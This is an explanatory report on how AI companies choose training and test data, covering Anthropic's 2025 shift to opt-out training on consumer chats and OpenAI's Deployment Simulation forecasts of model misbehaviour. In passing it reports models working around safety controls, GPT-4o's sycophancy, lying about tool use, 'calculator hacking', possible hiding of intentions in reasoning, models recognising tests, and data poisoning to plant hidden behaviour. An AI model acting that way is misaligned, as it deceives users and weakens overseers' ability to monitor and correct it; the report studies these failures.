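# How AI companies' choices about training data affect capability, safety, legal risk and trust

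## Where AI training data comes from and what excluding it can change

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn mostly from text, but also from images, sound and video. The companies that build them leave out some of the user conversations, licensed material and web content they could get, because a law or contract forbids its use, it looks dangerous, or using it would embarrass them. A company's data provenance policy sets out which sources of data it may collect, keep, train on or test with, and on what terms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines provenance as the ability to show how the company obtained each source and under what terms.

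Much of what outsiders know about these policies comes from European law. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe must publish a summary of their training content, following the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Companies that don't can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries and thought 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Companies need not disclose the exact mix of sources, so a summary can show that a company trained on its users' chats without showing how much of the training data came from them.

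### Five sources

Scraped data is material that automated programs called crawlers copy from websites. OpenAI's crawler is GPTBot and Anthropic's is ClaudeBot. Both companies also draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that Common Crawl does not filter for copyright status, personal information or quality.

Licensed data comes with the rights holder's permission, usually for money. Openly licensed text needs no separate deal, because its licence lets anyone use, change and share it. Companies describe their deals differently. Anthropic answers yes on commercial licensing agreements in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5. OpenAI answers "other" in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and explains that it enters into broad partnerships, some of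 which include access to non-public archives.

User data means the prompts, files, model replies and feedback that come from people using a company's products. It can also come from products other than the chatbot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists data from users of Google's products and services as well as their conversations with the model.

Companies also commission data. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes paid workers who choose between model answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

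The last source is synthetic data, which is the output of other models. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated training material for GPT-6 Astra. Synthetic data can undermine any exclusion rule, because an older model may have learned from a source that the company now excludes, and its output may carry some of that material into the new model. If the generating model is not on the market, the European Commission requires the company to describe that model's training data, if known, as far as necessary to stop companies from avoiding the other disclosures.

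### Four uses, and storage

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large general collection. Post-training then uses more specific material to shape how the model behaves. Google DeepMind's list of post-training data for Gemini 3 Pro includes example instructions, human judgements about which answer is better, and data for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the better attempts.

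Safety testing does not change the model. Human or automated testers give it prompts and count the bad replies. They can write the prompts themselves or take them from production traffic, the real requests that a released model receives. OpenAI did both for GPT-6 Astra, testing it on difficult requests from production and on attacks that human testers devised. The remaining use is live monitoring, which means checking traffic for misuse or misbehaviour while a model works. Such events may be very rare. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety controls or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

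A policy can allow any of these uses and forbid the rest. Storing data is a separate permission. Data retention is how long a company stores prompts and replies, whether or not it trains on them. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six US developers and concluded that all six appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. So a company may still store the conversations of someone who has refused training. Deleting a chat also does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

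Business contracts tend to state separately whether the provider may train on customer data and whether it may store that data. Google Cloud promises customers of its Gemini assistant that it does not train on their prompts or the replies, and promises separately that it does not store the data unless the customer tells it to. A provider could make the first promise without the second. Under a strict contract term called zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and replies after processing a request, so it cannot use them for later safety testing.

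The EU summaries cover data used from pretraining through fine-tuning, but they have no heading for test data. A company can therefore comply fully without telling the public whose conversations it tests its models on.

### How users and websites refuse

Under opt-in, a company trains on a person's data only if that person agrees, while under opt-out it may do so unless the person objects. The default therefore determines whether the data of people who never open the settings page can be used. King and colleagues, relying mostly on policies in force in May 2025, found that all six developers appeared to train on consumer chats by default. Google's policy used both rules, allowing training on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Business terms usually exclude customers' traffic from training unless the customer agrees to share it.

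The remaining conversations are the eligible chats, which a company's policy lets it train on because the user opted in or did not opt out. They overrepresent consumers relative to businesses and, among consumers, people who did not mind their chats being used or did not notice that they had a choice, so they are not a random sample of all chats.

Websites refuse collection mainly through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may not copy. The file is only a request, so a crawler's operator can ignore it and still fetch the page. OpenAI says it designed GPTBot to follow these instructions and did not design it to get past paywalls or captchas. A site can also use the file to allow crawling but refuse training. Google's setting for this, Google-Extended, controls whether Google may train future Gemini models on the content it crawls from a publisher's site, according to Stanford CRFM's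 *Google Transparency Report*.

Once copies of data are stored on other sites, it is harder for owners to refuse their use in AI training and harder for collectors to obey a refusal. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion links to web images with their accompanying text. The images are often stored on a hosting company's servers rather than on the owner's own site. Owners expressed their wishes through inconsistent channels, and the systems that collect AI data did not fully respect those wishes.

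### What leaving data out can change

Four outcomes matter in judging any such policy. Capability is how well the model performs its tasks. Safety covers how the model behaves and whether the company's tests would reveal bad behavior. Legal exposure is the risk of lawsuits, fines and court orders. Trust is the willingness of users, business customers and publishers to keep sharing their data.

The best way to measure how excluding data affects capability would be to train two models that differ only in that data and compare their scores. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model, so they often have to rely on the company's claim that a source helped or that leaving it out did not hurt performance.

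For safety tests, the question is one of representativeness: how closely the data used to train or test a model matches the situations it meets in use. Here simple arithmetic gets quite far. Suppose a company wants to know how often its model gives a harmful reply, and its policy lets it examine a share p of all conversations. Write r_in for the failure rate in the visible conversations and r_out for the rate in the excluded ones. The true rate across all traffic is

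r = p·r_in + (1 − p)·r_out

A company that measures only the visible part reports r_in. Subtracting the true rate from that figure gives the error:

r_in − r = (1 − p)(r_in − r_out)

Suppose the company sees 60% of conversations, so p = 0.6, and the model fails 20 times per 100,000 conversations in the visible traffic and 80 times per 100,000 in the excluded traffic. The true rate is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 44 per 100,000, but the company measures 20, less than half the true rate. Over ten million conversations, it would expect 2,000 failures, but there would be 4,400.

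The error disappears if the company can see every conversation, or if the model fails as often in the excluded conversations as in the visible ones. The rates may differ, since businesses may give a model longer and more complicated jobs than consumers do, and people may opt out because they discuss sensitive things. But the model could also fail less often in the excluded conversations, in which case the company would think its model is worse than it is.

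Survey researchers have used this formula for years. *Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users* (Hsia, Zhao and Town, 2020) used a telephone survey of 402,578 US adults to calculate what the results would have been if the survey had reached only internet users, which would have excluded 15% of the population.

| Share of adults reporting | Internet users | Non-users | Everyone | Error, in percentage points |
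|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or poor health | 14.8% | 38.2% | 18.3% | −3.5 |
| Current smoking | 15.4% | 19.7% | 16.1% | −0.7 |
| Binge drinking | 18.6% | 9.0% | 17.1% | +1.4 |

The same people are excluded in every row, yet the error is large for health, small for smoking and in the opposite direction for drinking. The direction can also change within one question, as internet users smoked less than non-users overall but more among adults without a high school diploma. Similarly, a sample of an AI company's chats might give a fair picture of one kind of failure, such as factual mistakes, but a badly wrong picture of another.

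But the company cannot see r_out. According to *Impact of methodological "shortcuts" in conducting public health surveys*, US government guidance suggests analyzing bias whenever a survey excludes more than 15% of its population, ideally by observing some of the missing people. If that isn't possible, the researcher can try a range of guesses. In the invented example, an r_out of 40 would put the true rate at 28 per 100,000, and an r_out of 200 would put it at 92.

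### Why more of the same data does not help

A company with millions of visible conversations still has this problem, because a larger sample reduces only random sampling error. In the example, grading every visible conversation would still give a rate of 20 per 100,000. The course text *Total Survey Error framework* likewise notes that in surveys, an error in who is on the list does not depend on the sample drawn from it and would also affect a full census of the list.

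A bigger sample can make the company more confident in a wrong answer. If it grades 10,000 visible conversations, it should expect about two failures, few enough that a true rate of 44 per 100,000 remains quite possible. If it grades ten million, the usual 95% confidence interval narrows to about 19 to 21 per 100,000, which wrongly excludes 44.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the Big Data Paradox and gives an exact formula for it. The error of a sample average is the product of three terms: the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the data; the square root of (1 − f)/f, where f is the fraction of the population in the data; and the spread of the answers. Meng applied the formula to a survey on the 2016 US presidential election, in which supporting Donald Trump had a correlation of only about −0.005 with taking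 part and reporting that support. With 1% of eligible voters in the data, the second term is about 10, and for a near-even vote the spread is about 0.5. The error is then about 2.5 percentage points, roughly what one would expect from a random sample of 400 people, even though the 1% sample would contain 2.3 million. Meng compares good sampling to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup has been stirred.

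*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) similarly found that two very large surveys overestimated uptake by at least 10 percentage points, although both had taken steps against selection bias.

Testing even a modest sample of the excluded conversations would help far more than adding another ten million visible chats. If customers in the example let the company test on a random 50,000 of the excluded conversations, it would find about 40 failures, enough to place the overall rate between 34 and 54 per 100,000. The sample still needs tens of thousands of conversations because failures are rare, and a random 1,000 would probably contain one or none.

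### When exclusion makes a model safer

Companies still have reasons to exclude some data. A model can learn dangerous instructions or abusive language from its training text, and filtering may keep them out. OpenAI describes screening for illegal content with keyword rules, automated classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material. A model can also repeat private details from its training data, which excluding those details prevents. Removing only names and phone numbers gives partial protection, as King and colleagues note, because the rest of a conversation may still identify the person. Excluding data can also protect against tampering. Anyone can publish web pages with text meant to train hidden bad behavior into future models, and a company makes this harder by accepting only sources whose history it knows.

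These arguments apply to training but not to testing. A company may have good reason to exclude requests for help making a weapon from its training data, but if it also excludes them from its safety tests, it will not find out how its model answers them.

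## Anthropic's decision to train on consumer chats

Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), in force from June of that year, ruled out training on consumers' prompts and Claude's replies, except for chats that Anthropic's systems flagged for safety review, material that users reported (for instance by rating a reply) and chats from people who had explicitly opted in. On 28 August 2025 the company announced that it would instead train on consumer chats unless the user refused.

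Anthropic's 2024 policy let it use flagged chats to train its internal generative models and its safety classifiers, which are programs that score text for harmful content. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) incorrectly reported that feedback had until then been the only exception to Anthropic's practice of not training on consumer chats.

### The new rule

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) applied the change to Free, Pro and Max accounts, including when those accounts use the programming tool Claude Code. It excluded Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and the API, which developers use to connect their own software to Claude. Anthropic trains on business customers' chats only if the customers join its Development Partner Program, send feedback or otherwise opt in.

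New users chose during sign-up, and existing users saw a pop-up. The Verge's report *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (2025) described a heading about updated terms, a big black "Accept" button and, in smaller print below, a switch that allowed training and was already on. The pop-up gave 28 September as the date the terms took effect. Anthropic then moved the date to 8 October, and its change log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, lists the move as a minor update without giving a reason. After 8 October, users had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

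The rule covers only new or resumed chats. An old conversation therefore stayed out of training unless its author picked it up again.

Anthropic also changed how long it stores data. The table draws on the announcement and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and on its *Data input controls and audit* for the earlier periods.

| | Before the change | Now, if the user allows training | Now, if the user refuses |
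|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on ordinary chats | Only after opt-in | Yes | No |
| Trains on chats the user rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trains on chats flagged for safety review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stores ordinary chats | 30 days | Up to 5 years | 30 days |
| Stores rated chats | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Stores flagged chats | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years |

According to the help page, the 30 days start when a user deletes a chat, so a chat that nobody deletes can presumably stay in the account for longer. Anthropic keeps the five-year copies in its training systems in what it calls a de-identified format. The new period was shorter than the old one for rated chats but roughly 60 times as long for ordinary chats. Anthropic justified the increase as support for model development and safety improvements. King and colleagues warn that any large store of chats attracts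 hackers and may be used in lawsuits or government surveillance.

### What a refusal does not stop

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025 and were still the published version in June 2026. They allow training "unless you opt out of training through your account settings", but under them Anthropic will still train on two kinds of material from people who have opted out. A July 2026 revision of the privacy policy kept users' control over training.

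Feedback is one way that users who have refused training can still give Anthropic their conversations. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button stores the entire conversation, not just the reply being rated. If one of these users discusses an illness with Claude at length and then gives one bad answer a thumbs-down, the company receives the whole discussion.

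The other kind is chats that Anthropic flags for safety review. Users can avoid the feedback exception by never rating a reply, but they have little control over whether a chat is flagged, since a detector can flag a harmless one by mistake. The terms let Anthropic use flagged chats to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance our safety research". That last purpose is broader than those in Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, which in August 2026 still mentioned only detecting violations of the usage policy and enforcing it, including by training models for the company's safety team.

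Even when the switch is on, Anthropic does not train on "incognito" chats, on chats that the user has deleted, or on raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies their text into the conversation. If a user turns the switch off, Anthropic stops using their earlier chats for future training, but those chats remain in training runs already under way and in models already trained.

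### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic predicted that the chats would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It also said the chats would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

The first claim is plausible, especially for coding. A session in Claude Code can show what a programmer asked for, what the model tried and whether the programmer accepted the result. Finished code on a public website shows much less of this.

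The claim about detection is harder to assess, because Anthropic could already train on flagged chats. In an invented example, a million chats include 1,000 harmful ones, and a detector flags 800 of those along with 5,000 harmless chats. Under the old rule, the company could train on all 5,800 flagged chats, including every false alarm, so it already had much of what it needed to reduce false alarms. It lacked the 200 harmful chats that the detector missed, which are scattered among 994,200 unflagged chats, about one in every 5,000. The new rule lets the company train on unflagged chats from users who did not refuse, so it should help more with missed harm than with false alarms, provided the company can find so few harmful chats among so many.

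Anthropic's announcement predicts these gains but gives no figures for any of them, and neither do its later help pages or log of policy changes. Measuring the detector's improvement would take fairly little compute. Anthropic could train one version with the newly eligible chats and one without, run both on the same conversations, and publish how many harmful chats each missed and how many harmless ones each flagged. Measuring the effect on coding would take far more compute, because it would require training two language models that differ only in whether they were trained on the chats.

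### How user ratings helped make GPT-4o a flatterer

More user data can also make a model worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

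The cause lay in reinforcement learning, during which OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

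Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for a share w of the total reward, the two answers score

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one third. With w at 0.2, the frank answer still leads by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second new signal favors flattery just as much and also has a weight of 0.2, the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.68, even though either signal alone would leave the frank answer ahead. OpenAI reported a similar pattern, in which each change had looked beneficial on its own.

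How much the ratings contributed is unclear. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's account gives neither the weights nor the result of a test without the rating signal. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It later said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the shift.

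User approval then misled OpenAI a second time, before release. The company compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of users on the old one, and the people with the new version seemed to like it. The results of OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none of its release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

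Yet user data also helped expose the problem. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the release and concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.

The episode does not refute Anthropic's claim, because a chat and a rating are different kinds of data. If trained reviewers label chats as harmful or harmless, a detector learns from the reviewers' judgment, whatever the user thought of the reply. A company can also use chats to test a model, as OpenAI does. The risk comes from rewarding a model for pleasing its users. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement which methods it will apply to the chats, and it still collects ratings even from people who have opted out of training.

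### Six companies' policies compared

Until this change, Anthropic was the only one of the six US developers King and colleagues studied that required adult consumers to opt in before it trained on their chats. The others were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, the six hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

The researchers collected 28 documents, starting from each company's main privacy policy and following its links. They also opened new chatbot accounts to find the documents users see at sign-up and in the settings. They labeled the passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law and some new ones for language models. A second team member reviewed each person's labels.

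The evidence for training by default is stronger for some companies than for others. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that the company might keep users' interactions and use them to improve its AI models. They found no clear way to opt out for Amazon or Meta users.

The paper is not quite consistent about how long companies keep chats. Its text says that all six companies appear to keep some chats indefinitely, but its comparison marks only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so. Google's default was 18 months, or three years for chats that human reviewers had read.

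King and colleagues also concluded that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. For Google, they relied on its written opt-in rule for teenagers. They inferred it for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI because those companies admitted users from the age of 13 and did not mention treating them differently. It is unclear whether Amazon does admit 13-year-olds, since it does according to the paper's text but not according to the paper's comparison of the companies. Microsoft excluded logged-in users under 18 from training. Anthropic barred under-18s from Claude but did not check ages when people opened accounts. Under its July 2026 privacy policy, it may ask users to confirm their age or identity.

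A study of policies can show what companies permit themselves to do, but it reveals much less about what they actually do. Companies often write that they "may" use chats, and the researchers counted this as training unless the company explicitly ruled it out. They could not tell how many chats went into a model or how thoroughly a company had cleaned them. Microsoft was the only company they found that described how it removes particular kinds of personal information from chats, though they noted that others might do so without mentioning it. Anthropic now says on its help pages that it separates chats from user IDs and filters or obscures sensitive data.

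Companies can also break their own policies. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the dating site OkCupid broke its privacy policy in 2014 by giving about three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. Someone who read that policy at the time would have concluded the photos were safe.

### Whether a pre-set switch is consent

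King and colleagues argue that training by default conflicts with the principle of consent, which requires people to knowingly agree to the use of their data. Most people keep default settings, especially when they can't see the effect, and few know what training on their chats involves. The researchers want lawmakers to require that users opt in.

In Anthropic's favor, it asked users whether it could train on their chats. Nobody could go on using Claude after 8 October 2025 without making a selection, whereas users of other services may never learn that a training setting exists. Anthropic also emailed its users about the change, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), an entry by Open Terms Archive, which records changes to the terms of online services. King and colleagues write that most users will not opt out unless a company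 clearly prompts them or makes it easy, and the pop-up did both.

The pop-up combined acceptance of the new terms with permission to train, and the training switch was on by default. Anyone who pressed the large button to accept the terms without turning the switch off also agreed to training, whether or not they had noticed it. Anthropic's records would show the same selection for someone who wanted to help improve Claude and someone who just wanted to dismiss the pop-up. If 90% of users left the switch on, that would be weak evidence that they were willing, whereas the same figure would be strong evidence if they had chosen between two equally prominent buttons with neither selected in advance. Anthropic could have required that choice just as easily, though it would probably have received fewer chats.

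Anthropic's announcement makes users' choice sound more active than its terms do. It describes users allowing the company to use their data, whereas the terms permit this use unless they opt out. Wheeler also notes that the revised privacy policy cites Anthropic's "legitimate interest" in ensuring AI has a positive impact on society. In European data protection law, legitimate interest is a ground for using personal data without consent. Every company in the study by King and colleagues that referred to that law relied on this ground.

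### The FTC's warning about quiet changes

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had already warned AI companies about rewriting their privacy promises. Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024) describes a blog post of 13 February 2024 in which FTC staff wrote that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The staff cited a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold "Hooked on Phonics" reading products and had changed its policy to let it share customers' data without telling them or getting their consent.

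Anthropic announced the new terms publicly, showed every existing user a pop-up and excluded old chats unless users resumed them, so its change does not fit that description well. The treatment of resumed chats comes closest to a retroactive change. If someone adds a question to a conversation from early 2025, the earlier part may also become eligible for training, even though they wrote it when Anthropic promised not to train on it by default.

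The post was only guidance, and the agency's leadership has changed since. The FTC has removed at least three other AI posts from the same period, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. One of them was about the risk of AI harming consumers, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*. The post on changed terms was still on the FTC's website in May 2026.

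The underlying law has not changed. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the FTC has become more reluctant to restrict AI products but still pursues companies that deceive their customers. In December 2025 the agency set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after concluding that the service was not illegal just because customers could use it to write fake reviews. In July 2026 it proposed a policy on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers, and warned that a disclosure hidden in fine print would not protect those companies. That proposal is not about training data, but the same reasoning would count against a company that put a new training rule only in its terms of service.

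The FTC still enforces privacy policies. In March 2026 it reached a settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group over the photos sent to Clarifai, and the head of its consumer protection bureau said that the agency "enforces the privacy promises that companies make", according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). There was no fine, but Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified to the agency that it had deleted the photos and the facial-recognition models trained on them. King and colleagues list three earlier cases in which the FTC made companies delete both their data and their algorithms, though none involved a large developer of language models. Such an order could cost a large developer far more than a fine, because the developer might have to retrain a whole model to remove the disputed chats.

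## OpenAI's safety tests on real ChatGPT conversations

A company can use its users' chats to test a model as well as to train it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a method called Deployment Simulation, in which OpenAI gives an unreleased model the beginning of a real ChatGPT conversation and sees how the model replies. Citing its privacy policy, OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, so the safety tests left out people who had refused training.

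Most safety tests use prompts that testers wrote to provoke failures, or real prompts on which earlier models failed. These tests show that a model can give a bad reply, but not how often users will receive one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of rate for GPT-5.4. On the harassment prompts in Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of difficult real prompts, the model gave an unsafe reply 21% of the time. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, it produced harassing content in about 0.063% of replies.

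### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to plan a holiday and then asked about train times. To test GPT-5.4, the researchers might draw the message about trains at random from eligible user messages. They keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and delete everything after it. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply in an environment that imitates ChatGPT. The user never sees this reply, so the test cannot harm them, but the researchers also don't learn how the user would have reacted. In early experiments, the researchers tried simulating several turns and found that this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

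An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any important ones and finalize the grading instructions for every behavior on the list. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, marks whether each reply shows a given behavior, and the share of replies it marks is the forecast for that behavior. After release, it grades GPT-5.4's real replies using the same instructions, and the researchers compare the two rates.

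In the paper, r(X → Y) is the rate of a behavior when model X answers prefixes from model Y's users, and r(X) is the rate once X is in real use. The forecast for r(5.4) is r(5.4 → 5.2), the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's users.

A forecast can closely match the outcome even if the grader is inaccurate. If a grader misses half of a model's lies both before and after release, the forecast can look perfect although both figures are half the true rate. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports. For misaligned behavior, the grader also reads the model's reasoning, and they warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions when they reason.

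### The conversations OpenAI used and left out

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It includes only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

| Model | Dates of the conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
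| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

Besides the chats of people who had opted out of having them used for training, the researchers left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. They also left out chats with file attachments, because their software could not yet process them. They acknowledge that their figures best represent the traffic that remained.

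For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine concern misaligned behavior, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to work in the background after the conversation has stopped. The list does not include sycophancy, which led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update in 2025, but it does include two related behaviors, encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing a user's delusions.

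### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers first checked whether the simulation could predict if a behavior would become more or less common than in the previous model. They could compare it with Challenging Prompts on 27 changes, covering nine kinds of harmful content across three releases. Thirteen of these changes were large, meaning the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 (92%), while Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54%). Across all 20 behaviors, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

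The gap between 92% and 54% is based on few cases. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model's unsafe rate on that test was 0.0%, so it could not predict a change in either direction. On the 14 smaller changes, Challenging Prompts did slightly better, getting nine right to the simulation's eight. Nine of the 13 large changes come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the researchers studied only in retrospect. The other four come from GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right while Challenging Prompts got two.

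Predicting the rate itself is harder. The table gives nine of the 20 results for GPT-5.4 in cases per 100,000 replies, including the most and least accurate forecasts.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
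| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. It also predicted an increase in extremism, but a much smaller one than occurred. It did not predict the increase in emotional reliance, which became about two and a half times as common. The 92% figure excludes that failure because Challenging Prompts offered no comparison for that behavior.

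Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the simplest forecast, that each behavior would stay as common as in the previous model. They scored each method by how probable its forecasts made the observed number of cases. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

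One reason is that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, so the old rates were hard to beat. The simulation was more accurate than the old rates for eight of the 11 behaviors that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. In its announcement, OpenAI reported the advantage on large changes but not the overall result. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* likewise reported the 92% but not the failure to beat the old rates.

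Large changes matter most when a company decides whether to release a model. But the company finds out which changes were large only afterwards, so it cannot limit the simulation to the cases where it works best. Still, a forecast that copies the old rates can never warn of a new problem, however accurate it is on average.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 results from three releases. Forecasts can correlate well with real rates even without a simulation, because common behaviors tend to stay common and rare ones rare. For GPT-5.4, the paper's figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for using the old rates as the forecast. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

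The team published its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance so that it could not adjust them to fit the results. It registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release according to the paper, and replaced it on 20 April after improving the simulation. People had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

The researchers later found two mistakes, both of which had made their method look better than it was. One had weakened the forecasts from Challenging Prompts. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. After the corrections, the simulation still beat Challenging Prompts at predicting rates (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes. The forecasts of 6 March did not clearly beat either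 Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13) or the old rates (p = 0.64).

### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. This appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases. Their automated audit found it when they simulated GPT-5.1's release in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they expected 17 cases per million replies, but the actual rate was 352 per million.

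To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. This lets them split the ratio of forecast to real rate into two parts:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left-hand brackets show the effect of using older conversations, since the model and the simulated environment stay the same. The right-hand brackets show the effect of the simulated environment, since they compare simulated and real replies by the same model to users from the same period. The two effects can cancel out, so the forecast looks exact if older conversations halve a rate and the simulated environment doubles it.

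Differences between the test environment and ChatGPT caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect imitation of ChatGPT, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. If so, later forecasts should be better, but the paper does not test a new release with the corrected software.

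Even a perfect simulation would miss very rare failures. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, so OpenAI still needs tests designed to find the worst cases.

### Whether the model can recognize the test

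A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behavior.

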